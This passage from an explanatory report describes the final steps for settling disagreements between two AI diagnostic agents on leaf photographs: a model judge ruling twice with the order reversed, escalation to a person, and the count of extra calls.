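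5. **If the check reports olive-brown, ask a sighted judge (two calls).** The odds have now fallen to about 0.9 to 1. The judge receives the photograph and the two diagnoses, without the explanations, and chooses one of the two. It rules twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favours whichever comes first. The system accepts a consistent ruling only if the judge's own record on labelled disputes brings the odds to 9 to 1. The skin-lesion trial by Zhao and colleagues supports showing the judge the photograph, and JUPE supports leaving out the explanations.

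6. **Otherwise, send the leaf to a person (no extra calls).** The person should receive the photograph as well as the reports. The main support is the recommendation from Khan and colleagues and the arithmetic above. If the photograph is too blurred to show the colour, the person may need the leaf itself.

A disputed leaf therefore needs between zero and four calls beyond the two original reports, and this one needs two if the check finds orange spots. If every dispute used all four, the average would be about 1.7 extra calls per image at the public collection's rate of disagreement and 0.16 at the rate for the late-season tomato photographs. The builder also has to prepare the labelled leaves, each of which needs a confirmed diagnosis and a run through both agents and the colour check.
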